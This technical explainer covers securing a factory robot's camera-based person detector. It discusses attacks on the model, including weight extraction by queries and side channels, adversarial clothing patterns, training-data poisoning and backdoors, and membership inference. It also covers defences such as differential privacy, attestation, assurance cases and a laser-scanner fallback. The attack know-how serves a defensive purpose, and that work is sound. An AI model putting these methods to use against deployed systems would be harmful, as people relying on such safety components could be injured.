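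### Connecting the test to the robot

Those 300 trials are useful only if the robots in the factory have the same detector as the robot in the laboratory, so the manufacturer needs integrity evidence. The test report should include the hash of the signed manifest. If a robot's attestation later gives the same hash, the manufacturer can show that the test results apply to that robot's weights, thresholds and image processing.

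If the robot uses a quantised version of the model, the manufacturer has to run the trials on that version. It also has to repeat them after retraining, because a shirt that failed to fool version 4.0 might fool version 4.1. The new version's signature will be valid immediately, but the manufacturer will have no evidence about the shirt until someone tests it again.

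## Confidentiality attacks: copying the model and learning about its training data

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can much more easily design a pattern that hides people from it. The attacker might steal the weights file from the manufacturer's server, or buy a robot and work out the model from its outputs or from the signals the robot's chips emit. Attackers can also try to learn about the photographs used to train the model.

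| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker obtains | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction through queries | Answers to chosen images | A model that behaves similarly, or the weights | The copy's accuracy, or its agreement with the original |
| Extraction from hardware | A running device and measuring equipment | The network's structure, sometimes weights | Share of layers or weights recovered correctly |
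| Model inversion | Confidence scores or the weights | An image typical of a class, at worst a training image | Resemblance to real training images |
| Membership inference | A particular image and the model's answer to it | Whether that image was in the training set | Detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms |

### Copying through queries

The simple detector described earlier has weights 12, 7, 30 and 5. If it reports its total, an attacker who sets one pixel to 1 and the others to 0 gets that pixel's weight as the total, so four queries reveal the whole model. If it reports only "person" or "empty", the attacker has to search for the brightness at which the answer changes, which takes many more queries.

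Researchers have extended this idea to small neural networks by finding the inputs at which individual units switch on or off. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), these attacks rely on very precise arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on relatively small or simple networks. They do not work on the 16-bit image classifiers in that study, and probably would not work on a person detector.

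An attacker can train a network to imitate the detector without access to its weights, by collecting images and recording the detector's outputs for them. On the factory floor this would be slow, because an observer learns only whether the robot stops. Someone who owns the same type of robot can work much faster, especially if its diagnostic port shows confidence scores. Restricting those scores to authorised technicians is an easy precaution.

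### Copying from the hardware

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic field vary slightly with the calculation it performs. Security engineers call this kind of information leak a side channel. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025; published online in December 2024) describes a side-channel attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial chip that runs neural networks inside devices. The researchers recovered the type, size and settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy, but not the weights. They tested the method on networks as deep as ResNet-50. The attacker needs physical access to the chip and the ability to run other models on the same device, but doesn't need to see the target model's answers. The researchers reported the vulnerability to Google, according to a North Carolina State University press release by Shipman.

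Learning the model's structure alone can help an attacker. If the structure matches a published detector, the attacker knows which weights to download as a starting point. These weights are useful because a pattern made for one detector usually works much better on a related detector than on one with a different structure, as the clothing tests by Huang and colleagues showed.

#### Why the weights are harder to recover

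To find a weight, an attacker can guess its value and calculate how many bits inside the chip would change for each input if the guess were right. The guess whose predictions best match the measured power consumption is probably correct. This method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption keys.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to recover a whole trained network from noise-free measurements, which are far better than any real equipment can produce. Even so, recovering the exact weights of a simple network could take more than 150,000 measurements, compared with fewer than ten for an AES encryption key.

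Rounding causes much of the difficulty. On the three-digit processor from the earlier example, adding either 0.3 or 0.4 to a running total of 100 leaves it at 100, so two guesses for the next weight give the same predicted power consumption. The attacker also needs variation in the data to tell guesses apart, and data vary less in deeper layers, where the network has already discarded much of the detail in the image.

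A copy that performs as well as the original is easier to get. These are the noise-free results for three image classifiers:

| Model | Layers to recover | Weights | Measurements for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so a network's depth matters more than its size. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 would have cost over $5,000 in computing time.

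Noise makes the attack far harder. Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulated noise to the noise in BarraCUDA, an earlier attack that used real measurements of a small graphics processor. With 12.24 million measurements of a trained network, they recovered the exact values of 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% of those in the second. At ten images per second, our robot would take two weeks to process that many images.

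BarraCUDA's results were much better, but its conditions were easier. The network had random rather than trained weights, and each step used the correct values of all earlier weights, so mistakes couldn't accumulate. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated those conditions, they recovered 85.76% of the first layer and 76.39% of the second. Kraken, a 2026 attack by some of the same researchers, also assumes that the attacker knows the earlier weights. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes similar restrictions in an attack on a highly parallel accelerator, which recovered weights from only the first two layers and only for the simplest filters.

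Nobody appears to have stolen a complete, realistic detector through power measurements. Manufacturers can't treat this as proof of safety, partly because Qaiss and colleagues studied floating-point arithmetic and suggest that models using integers may be easier to attack. Quantised detectors on small robots often use integers. Attackers may also have simpler options, such as reading data that remain in memory after a device loses power. Kurian and colleagues list an earlier attack that recovered weights this way from an Intel accelerator. Designers can add countermeasures to the hardware, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) concerns retrofitting side-channel protection to Edge TPUs.

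### Preparing an evasion attack offline

With a copy of the model, an attacker can test millions of patterns on a computer at home and bring only the best one to the factory. Testing them on the robot would be slow, and someone would probably notice.

Qaiss and colleagues measured how useful an imperfect copy is for this purpose. They used copies of their small network to design image changes of up to 5 steps out of 255 in each colour value, then tested the altered images on the original network. A copy made from 5,000 noise-free measurements was about as effective as an exact copy, and more effective than a substitute trained on public images.

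An attacker can also benefit from a partial copy, long before recovering every weight. When the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest themselves, they needed fewer training images to match the original's accuracy. The more layers they had recovered, the better the resulting attacks transferred. These experiments used small photographs and tiny pixel changes, so they don't measure how often an attack printed on a shirt would transfer.

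#### Should a safety claim depend on secrecy?

Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. A detector's weights are a poor secret by that standard. Every robot in the fleet has the same weights, so a single theft exposes them all. Replacing a stolen model also takes longer than replacing a stolen key, because the manufacturer has to retrain and retest it, and the attacker's pattern may still work on the new version.

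Secrecy has some practical value. The traffic-sign stickers described earlier mostly failed, probably in part because the researchers had to design them on other models. But the manufacturer can't measure how much protection remains, because it may never learn that someone has copied the weights. It should test the robot against an attacker who has the weights and base its resistance claim on those results, treating any delay from secrecy as an extra benefit.

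Secrecy can also prevent proper testing. A supplier might refuse to show its weights to the robot maker's assessor, who then can't try the strongest attacks. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this by letting a supplier prove a statement about a model, such as its accuracy on certain images, without revealing the model.

The choice of test images is critical because a supplier who knows them in advance can train a model that scores over 99% in the audit but under 30% on new data from the same source. The proof is still valid, because the model does perform well on the audit images. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* and found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

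Their remedy is to make the supplier commit to a model cryptographically before the auditor selects the images. With 10,000 new images, they can limit the chance of a wrong verdict to 0.1%, but an accepted model's true error rate may be up to four percentage points above the agreed limit. That margin is far too large for a detector that should miss only one person in 10,000. The audit also does not cover printed patterns.

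### What records can show about copying

Copying a model doesn't change its weights, so the hash still matches and the robot still passes remote attestation. The tracing log has no new entry because nobody has made an intervention. prEN 50742 doesn't require confidentiality.

A server log can show which account downloaded the weights and when. This might expose an employee who had no reason to download them, but the log can't show what an authorised engineer did with the file afterwards. A broken seal can reveal that someone opened a robot, but only if the manufacturer sees that robot again, and an attacker who bought the robot can keep it.

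Contracts have a similar gap. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, notes that companies protect trade secrets with confidentiality agreements. These agreements don't bind someone who buys a product legitimately and learns its secrets by reverse engineering it.

If the manufacturer offers the detector as an online service, the manufacturer can log queries and look for an account that sends thousands of unusual images. An attacker can avoid notice by spreading the queries across several accounts or by sending ordinary photographs. On a robot, a high number of queries is weak evidence of an attack, since normal operation at ten images per second produces 864,000 a day.

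#### Encrypted execution

Trusted hardware provides stronger evidence. The manufacturer encrypts the weights and stores the key on a server, which releases it only after remote attestation shows that a genuine robot is running approved software. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that other programs can't read. The attestation and the record of the key's release support the claim that the server gave the key only to devices that reported the approved state.

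This would stop someone from copying the file off a stolen disk. Hardware that also encrypts its memory makes attacks on leftover memory contents much harder. But the detector often runs on a separate accelerator, so the protection has to cover that chip and its connection to the main processor. Kurian and colleagues list an earlier attack that recovered a network's structure partly by monitoring such a connection.

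Encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent side-channel measurements, because the chip has to use the decrypted weights in its calculations. Encryption also doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the model's behaviour through queries, because the robot has to respond to whatever is in front of its camera.

#### Tracing a copy

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copied model. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, which the owner can check only with access to the suspect model's file. Others are unusual answers to secret test images, which the owner can check through queries. ETSI presents watermarking as a way to prevent or detect theft and misuse, but also notes that an attacker may remove the mark, evade the ownership check or create doubt about who owns the model.

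A safety component should not use the query type of watermark without careful analysis, because secret inputs that produce unusual answers are a backdoor, even if the owner planted it. A manufacturer that watermarked its detector this way would have to show that none of the secret images could make the robot ignore a person.

Watermarks are also better suited to protecting a business than to preventing evasion. They can help a manufacturer prove that a competitor is selling its model, but someone who uses a stolen copy at home to design a shirt that evades the model never has to show the copy to anyone.

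### Learning about the images

In model inversion, an attacker searches for an image that the model assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. What the image reveals depends on what the class represents. In a face-recognition system with one class per employee, it may resemble a real employee. Our detector has a single class for all people, so the same search would more likely produce a vague human shape. An attacker who has the weights can use other methods. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that reconstructed training examples from a model's parameters.

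In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a model was trained on a particular example, such as a photograph from a customer's plant. Models often fit their training images slightly better than new ones, so unusually high confidence suggests that an image was in the training set. Average accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack, because an attacker who can identify even a few training images with near certainty can do real harm. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate, which is the share of images outside the training set that the attacker wrongly identifies as training images, and report how many training images the attack detects at that rate.

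Integrity evidence can reveal whether a particular image was in the training data. If the manufacturer publishes a list of the hashes of all training images, anyone with an exact copy of a photograph can hash it and check the list. The manufacturer can instead publish a single hash of the whole list and show the list only to an auditor.

The robot's logs are another target. The saved camera images show employees at work, and if the log also contains the detector's outputs, a thief gets many pairs of images and outputs without querying the model. Five minutes of images at ten per second gives 3,000 examples. The archive of released weights, which the manufacturer needs for accident investigations, contains every version of the model. The logs and the archive need encryption, access records and a deletion date that allows for the retention periods discussed earlier.

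*Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an electromagnetic attack on the Edge TPU that recovers a model's inputs. A robot that deletes every image after processing could still leak images to someone who measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it runs.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. It is a property of the training program, not of a particular weights file. Its definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one image.

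A training program *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ.

Training has to be random for this to work. The formula limits how much one image can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance, such as 0.00001.

This inequality limits membership inference. Suppose *D* contains the photograph that interests the attacker, and *D*′ has another photograph in its place. Let *S* be the set of all models from which the attacker would conclude that the photograph was in the training set. The probability on the left is then the attack's detection rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. Ignoring δ, the detection rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate.

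| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.73 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training set. At ε = 1, the attack would detect fewer than three of those 100 on average, along with 99 false positives. At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 2,981% on the detection rate, which is no restriction because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Swapping the two datasets in the definition gives a limit of 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful in practice.

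Attacks can fail even when ε is large. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite a test in which the best attacks demonstrated a privacy loss of 1.6, although the theoretical limit was 8. Attacks can only show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, so the true value lies between 1.6 and 8, and a manufacturer can't use failed attacks to prove that ε is small.

#### Training with noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each training step, the program:

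1. selects a random group of images
2. calculates separately how each image would change the weights
3. shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size
4. adds the changes together, adds random noise and averages the result
5. updates the weights.

The size limit prevents any one image from having a large effect, and the noise hides the remaining effect. Both usually reduce accuracy. *PAC to the Future* (2026) criticises differential privacy for losing usefulness at large scale.

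Private training, which limits how much each image can influence the model, can make a person detector less safe. If only three training images show someone in a rain poncho, the detector may learn little from them. A manufacturer that adopts private training should therefore retest the detector on unusual clothing and postures, as well as checking overall accuracy.

Differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model or evading it. It also doesn't hide facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of images taken on night shifts.

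### Proving that training was private

Process evidence can support this resistance claim much more directly than it can support claims about evasion or backdoors. The value of ε follows from the training procedure and its settings, so proof that the manufacturer followed the procedure is also evidence for the limit on membership inference. Even a perfect record of training doesn't show how the detector responds to a printed shirt, because that depends on what the network learned.

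An ordinary training log is weak evidence that a manufacturer added noise during training, since the manufacturer could write the log without adding any. Confidential-DPproof, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, replaces the log with a zero-knowledge proof. The manufacturer and an auditor agree on the training program and its settings, and the manufacturer commits to its dataset. The manufacturer then proves that it ran every step of DP-SGD correctly, without showing the auditor the images or the weights.

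A company could repeat training until it got noise that barely affected accuracy. To prevent this, the company commits to a secret random number before the auditor supplies another, and the training seed combines the two. Neither party can control the seed, and the auditor never learns it, because knowing it would help in recovering information about the images.

The researchers trained a classifier to 91% accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.00001. Training, including the proof, took about 100 hours. A detector trained on 200,000 factory images would probably take far longer. *VeriDP* describes a newer system that verifies each training step and combines the results into a compact proof.

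The manufacturer also has to show that the model on the robot comes from the one the proof covers. It can record the proven model in the build provenance and sign the version it installs. Quantisation doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if it uses only the finished weights, because nothing calculated from those weights alone can reveal more about the training images than the weights themselves do. If engineers use those images again to adjust the quantised model, the original proof no longer covers the result.

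#### Repeated images

Even a valid proof can give a misleading impression of privacy, because the company chooses the data. Luck and colleagues point out that the company can include several copies of the same record. The training program limits the influence of each copy but not their combined influence. With five copies at ε = 1, the relevant factor becomes e^5, or about 148, which removes the limit on detection at a 1% false positive rate. Their privacy argument is theoretical, since their main experiments concern accuracy and fairness.

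They suggest that each person sign their own record with a separate key, and that the company prove no key appears twice. They leave an efficient version, and a proof that it works against more general attacks, to future work.

In a factory, the training data would contain repeated images of the same person without any dishonesty. A camera that takes ten images per second records the same worker hundreds of times in a minute, and a certificate for ε = 1 covers only each individual image. The manufacturer could limit how many images of each person it uses and calculate ε for all of a person's images together. To enforce the limit, it would need a record of who appears in which image, and that record would be at least as sensitive as the images.

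## Building an argument from records to a resistance claim

A manufacturer that followed the advice so far would hold signed manifests, provenance attestations, approval records, logs, attack-test reports and perhaps a proof that training was private. An assessor still has to work out what each document supports and whether anything is missing. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. When the claim is that the system is safe, they call it a safety case.

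### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the robot stops for a person wearing a printed pattern". Evidence establishes a fact, such as that a robot stopped in all 300 trials. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, in this case that a robot with the same software as the tested one will stop in the same way. An argument that seems obvious is easy to leave unwritten, and then nobody checks it.

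Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram format for breaking each claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. The diagram also shows the context, the assumptions and any claims not yet supported. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers maintain them from the start of development until decommissioning. Security engineers use the same structure. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes that the road-vehicle standard ISO 21434 now requires cybersecurity arguments.

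*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a stricter method called Assurance 2.0, in which writers also record defeaters, or reasons why a step might fail. An argument with an unanswered defeater is incomplete. One kind of step in the method, called substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. In the paper's example, a claim about losses from past cyberattacks becomes a claim about future attacks that use AI.

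Arguments from integrity evidence often apply test results from one case to another. A matching hash is good evidence that results from a robot in the laboratory apply to a robot in the factory, but it is no evidence that results from tests with ordinary pedestrians apply to people wearing printed patterns.

### The AMLAS method

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it with a car's stop-sign detector:

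1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide what the car's safety requires of the detector. It has to find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images, report a false one in fewer than 1%, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something developers can measure, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector also has to reach that score in specified amounts of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
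3. **Data.** Developers check that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example's images came from Germany, so developers had to remove signs that British roads don't use.
4. **Learning.** They train candidate models and log the reasons for each choice.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers try the chosen model on images that the developers haven't used.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on its real hardware, test it again and monitor whether their assumptions still hold.

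Each stage has a GSN pattern with blanks for the developers to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system similar to our robot, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before release, so it suits a frozen person detector. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS for systems that learn by trial and error, where training and test plans replace fixed datasets.

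### What AMLAS leaves to security analysis

None of the conditions in the stop-sign example, such as fog, adapt to the detector. Paterson and colleagues recommend an "adversarial mindset" when choosing verification images, but they mean realistic difficulties such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Experts can estimate how thick fog gets on British roads, but the worst printed pattern depends on what the attacker knows and how long they spend designing it. Before a developer can add printed patterns to the list of conditions, somebody has to specify the attacker, and AMLAS doesn't explain how.

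The original AMLAS guide, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), mentions adversarial behaviour once, as a possible cause of erroneous inputs alongside sensor noise and complex surroundings. It requires developers to log such inputs and show that the system responds to them safely. Evidence about attacks therefore has a place in the safety case, but someone else has to produce it.

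Poisoning can enter through a step that the method treats as routine. In the stop-sign example, developers start from the weights of a model made for an autonomous truck, and they justify this in the log by the similarity of the driving scenes. A security analyst would also want the hash of those weights and a reason to believe they contain no backdoor. Confidentiality is harder to fit in because AMLAS considers only requirements that affect safety in operation, so the safety case would include theft of the weights only if someone had already realised that stolen weights help an attacker with evasion.

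Security guidance alone doesn't supply the argument from records to a resistance claim. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* covers attacks on models but states that it is not a comprehensive assurance framework and provides no checklist.

Two IEC documents connect safety and security for industrial equipment in general. TS 63074 (IEC, 2023) identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter when a security threat could leave a machine unable to operate safely. According to the Slovenian standards body SIST (2024), the specification doesn't cover the design of devices within the safety control system, so it probably gives little help with a camera that has its own processor. TR 63069 (IEC, 2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together.

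In *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, Ladkin (2020) criticises the IEC guidance for an overly strong notion of a "security environment" and an incomplete type of risk analysis. The criticism seems especially relevant to cameras. A safety engineer might reasonably assume that a controller in a locked cabinet has protected surroundings, but a camera takes its input from outside the cabinet, so someone could attack it without breaking in by walking past in a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern.

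A workable arrangement is to keep separate safety and security cases and link them through their assumptions. The robot's safety case assumes that the approved detector is running and that it finds people who are trying to hide. The security case then has to support the first assumption with attestation and the second with attack tests. If the security team withdraws a claim, the safety team can see which of its own claims have lost support.

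### A worked case: version 1.3 to version 1.4

For example, early in the robot's life, version 1.3 of its detector misses people who wear a pattern published online. The manufacturer adds 3,000 training images, many of them showing people in printed patterns, retrains the network, quantises it to 8 bits as before and calls the result version 1.4. Outside contributors supplied 400 of the new images, with a limit of 20 per contributor.

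The manufacturer wants to claim that a robot running version 1.4 stops before it touches a person in its path, even if that person is trying to avoid detection. The claim covers an attacker who may have the model's weights, wear any printed pattern on the upper body and have contributed up to 40 training images under two names, but not one who opens the robot. A separate confidentiality claim is that a thief with the robot's storage can't read the weights, and that nobody can use the model to find out whether a particular worker appears in the training images.

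| Attack | Record | What it proves | Missing premise | Test or design measure | What would defeat the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Dataset hash, checked as training started | Training began with the approved images | The approved images were clean | Second review of labels; a limit per contributor, with voting submodels | One person holds several accounts |
| Poisoning | Build provenance | Version 1.4 came from the named weights, code and data | The starting weights and the training server were sound | An exact repeat by another team; backdoor scans | The published weights already had a backdoor |
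| Poisoning | Approval record | An authorised person accepted a named test report | The tests would have exposed a dangerous fault | The approver tests on images that the developers haven't seen | No test image contains the trigger |
| Evasion | Signature check at start-up | The robot's files are those of version 1.4 | Version 1.4 stops for people in printed patterns | 300 stopping trials with patterns designed from its weights | Someone designs a better pattern |
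| Evasion | Attestation result | The robot reported version 1.4's hash at a given time | The weights in memory haven't changed since | Repeated hashing of the weights in memory | An intruder controls the checking program |
| Evasion | Event log with no entries | No monitor noticed a problem | A monitor would notice an attack | Comparison with a laser scanner | Both sensors miss the person |
| Confidentiality | Download log | These accounts fetched the weights | Nobody passed on a copy | Few authorised accounts; encrypted files | An authorised engineer leaks the file |
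| Confidentiality | Key-release log | The server sent the key only to robots that reported approved software | The running chip doesn't leak the weights | Side-channel tests; no confidence scores on the diagnostic port | The attacker has better equipment than the testers |
| Confidentiality | Training log with a value for ε | The manufacturer recorded a privacy setting | Training really added the noise, and ε covers a whole person | Zero-knowledge proof; a limit on images per person | The limit missed repeated images of one worker |

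The evasion rows give the strongest result. If the robot stops in all 300 trials, the earlier 1% limit on the success rate of such patterns applies to version 1.4, and to the whole fleet if the hashes match. The result would be invalid if the testers reused the patterns that defeated version 1.3, which version 1.4 was trained on, instead of designing new ones from version 1.4's weights.

The evidence in the poisoning rows doesn't support the resistance claim. A limit on contributions gives a mathematical guarantee only if many submodels vote, and this robot runs a single detector. Reviews, scans and repeated training make a backdoor less likely, but they can't rule out a trigger that nobody tried. The manufacturer should mark this part of the case as unsupported. It can then either narrow the claim to say that training used the approved inputs, which the records do support, or add protection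 that doesn't depend on the model.

The confidentiality rows could all fail without affecting the claim about stopping, because the stopping trials already assumed that the attacker had the weights.

Arguing only that version 1.4 resists attack at least as well as the already approved version 1.3 would be very weak here, because version 1.3's failure against a published pattern is the reason for the update. A manufacturer might still prefer this argument because it is easier to make. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning as common for AI, and note that the existing systems used for comparison often never had formal certification.

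### When test results expire

AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. When deployment involves quantisation, Paterson and colleagues also rerun the verification tests on the real hardware. The same reasoning applies to attack tests:

| Change | New manifest hash? | Poisoning checks | Evasion trials | Confidentiality tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Yes | Repeat all | Repeat all, with new patterns | Repeat all |
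| New quantisation or compilation | Yes | Scan the new file | Repeat all, with new patterns | Repeat side-channel tests |
| Higher confirmation threshold | Yes | None | Repeat all | None |
| Different camera or lens | Usually not | None | Repeat all | None, if the processor is the same |
| New site | No | None | Repeat for new lighting, distances and layouts | None |
| New attack method published | No | Repeat if it affects scans or triggers | Repeat with the new method | Repeat if it affects copying or privacy |

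The first three changes are easy to enforce. Each test report contains the hash of the manifest the testers used, so the report for version 1.3 can't be mistaken for a report on version 1.4. The fleet manager could refuse to give work to any robot whose attested hash has no current test report, so nobody would have to remember that the old results had expired.

A hash can also change for a trivial reason, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a description file. The manufacturer can then use the manifest's entries to show that the weights, thresholds, image processing and runtime are identical, and keep the results.

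The last three rows are more dangerous because the hash may stay the same. If a technician fits a wider lens, every person looks smaller to the detector, but the robot still attests correctly. The test report should therefore also record the camera and lens, the range of lighting and distances, the attack methods and the date. If the camera can identify itself, the fleet manager can check part of this automatically, but somebody has to visit a new site. For new attack methods, the manufacturer needs a fixed review date and a person who follows the research.

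Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier can update at any time, so the owner can't assume the assured configuration won't change. Integrity measures solve this problem well on the robot. If the robot accepts only manifests signed by the manufacturer, a supplier's new model can't run until the manufacturer has had a chance to test it.

### Giving the model no safety credit

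Much of this work is unnecessary if the robot's safety doesn't depend on the detector. The manufacturer can fit a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane near the floor and signals a stop when anything enters a set zone. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, so neither a printed shirt nor a backdoor in the camera network affects it. The robot can still use the detector to plan routes and slow down early, but the detector is not a safety function.

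Hawkins and colleagues let engineers place lighter requirements on a learned component when a conventional one provides redundancy. The aircraft sign detector in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* similarly faces lighter requirements because pilots remain the main protection against entering a closed area. The safety assessment therefore classes a lost alert as minor and allows it up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

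*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version called a Simplex architecture. A learned controller runs the machine while a monitor watches it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. On our robot, the scanner is the monitor and cutting power to the wheels is the fallback. The monitor shouldn't rely on the detector's confidence score, because that score can be very high even when the detector has been fooled.

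#### Common causes

The argument for the scanner holds only if whatever disables the detector leaves the scanner working. Dust or a power fault can disable both sensors, but a robot that cuts power to its wheels when the scanner's signal disappears handles these failures safely. A greater concern is an intruder who can change the scanner's settings over the network that carries the detector's updates, so the settings need their own access controls and checks.

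The scanner can also depend on the detector in a less obvious way, through changes to the size of the scanner's zone. Many mobile robots use a long zone at high speed and a short one at low speed. The scanner remains independent of the detector if measured wheel speed selects the zone. But if the detector can select the short zone when it detects no people, a printed shirt that hides its wearer from the detector can shrink the zone while the robot is moving fast. The detector is then part of the safety function again, regardless of what is written in the safety case.

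#### Unnecessary stops

A scanner also stops the robot for pallets, doors and rubbish. Suppose objects enter the zone 30 times an hour and each stop lasts 15 seconds. The robot then loses 7.5 minutes an hour, or 12.5% of its working time. Staff may respond by shrinking the zone or bypassing the scanner, which is worse than failing to plan for the stops.

If the camera network could overrule the scanner whenever it recognised a pallet, an attacker could defeat the scanner just by making a person look like a pallet. It is safer to use the network to steer the robot around pallets before they reach the zone. If an attacker fools the network, the robot then stops more often but doesn't hit anyone.

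#### Tasks that a scanner can't do

A laser scanner can measure the distance to a stop sign but can't read it. It can also miss someone leaning over the robot's path from a platform, because it covers only the plane near the floor. In an orchard, leaves and branches might keep the zone permanently occupied. Fast vehicles may need to start braking before a person is within the scanner's range.

Some of these tasks have other independent protection, such as a map that lists the stop signs or a barrier that keeps people off the platform. Without such protection, part of the safety claim depends on the model, and the manufacturer needs the full set of attack tests. Our factory robot should rely on the scanner to stop it. The scanner also protects people in its plane against the backdoor that we couldn't rule out from the poisoning rows.

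### Quick security fixes and slow safety checks

Suppose the robot has no scanner, and the pattern that defeats version 1.3 appears online on a Monday. A frozen model always produces the same output for the same image, so a pattern that works reliably will keep working on the whole fleet until the manufacturer changes something. The security team wants to release version 1.4 that week.

The safety team needs longer because 300 stopping trials at five minutes each take 25 hours, and the testers first have to design new patterns. They also have to repeat the ordinary detection tests. If an independent assessment takes another three weeks, the fleet could run a detector with a publicly known weakness for a month. But releasing version 1.4 untested might replace that weakness with a fault that affects people even when no one is attacking the system.

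Running the new version in shadow mode speeds up part of the work. Version 1.4 processes the same images as version 1.3 but doesn't control the robot, and engineers compare the results. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue for keeping such results separate for each situation, because a single failure rate can hide poor performance in one of them. For example, version 1.4 might miss one of 9,900 people in normal light and five of 100 at a dark loading dock. The combined miss rate is 0.06%, but the rate at the dock is 5%.

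The method also calculates how uncertain each result is. With two possible outcomes and *n* observations, the uncertainty is usually 2 ÷ (*n* + 2). That gives 0.0002 for normal light, 0.02 for the dock and 1, the maximum, for situations with no observations, such as people wearing newly designed patterns, who don't appear in ordinary factory images. Shadow mode can therefore shorten the ordinary safety tests, but not the attack tests.

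Many security fixes don't require a new detector. If the manufacturer patches the robot's network software and the detector's manifest hash stays the same, the attack results still apply to the model. Engineers still have to check that the patch hasn't slowed the detector's response. Designing the network software and the detector as separate parts lets the security team release most fixes within days.

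When the detector itself has to change, the manufacturer needs a temporary measure that it has already tested. It could approve a slow mode in advance and switch the fleet to it on the Monday. Halving the robot's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter, but a pattern that hides someone completely would still keep the robot from stopping for them, so the mode should also keep the robots out of areas where people walk. If the manufacturer has no such mode ready, it should take the robots out of service until version 1.4 has passed its tests.

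## When the law accepts one kind of evidence for another

A manufacturer that has finished its attack tests must still satisfy the law, which may not require those tests. EU product law often accepts a document in place of direct proof. A product that meets a listed standard or holds a listed certificate gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the requirements the document covers. Several of these rules concern cybersecurity. A certificate for our robot's signed updates and encrypted connections might wrongly count as proof that its detector resists attack by a printed shirt.

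### The attacks named in the AI Act

The AI Act applies its main product requirements to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

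- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws, which the paragraph doesn't define.

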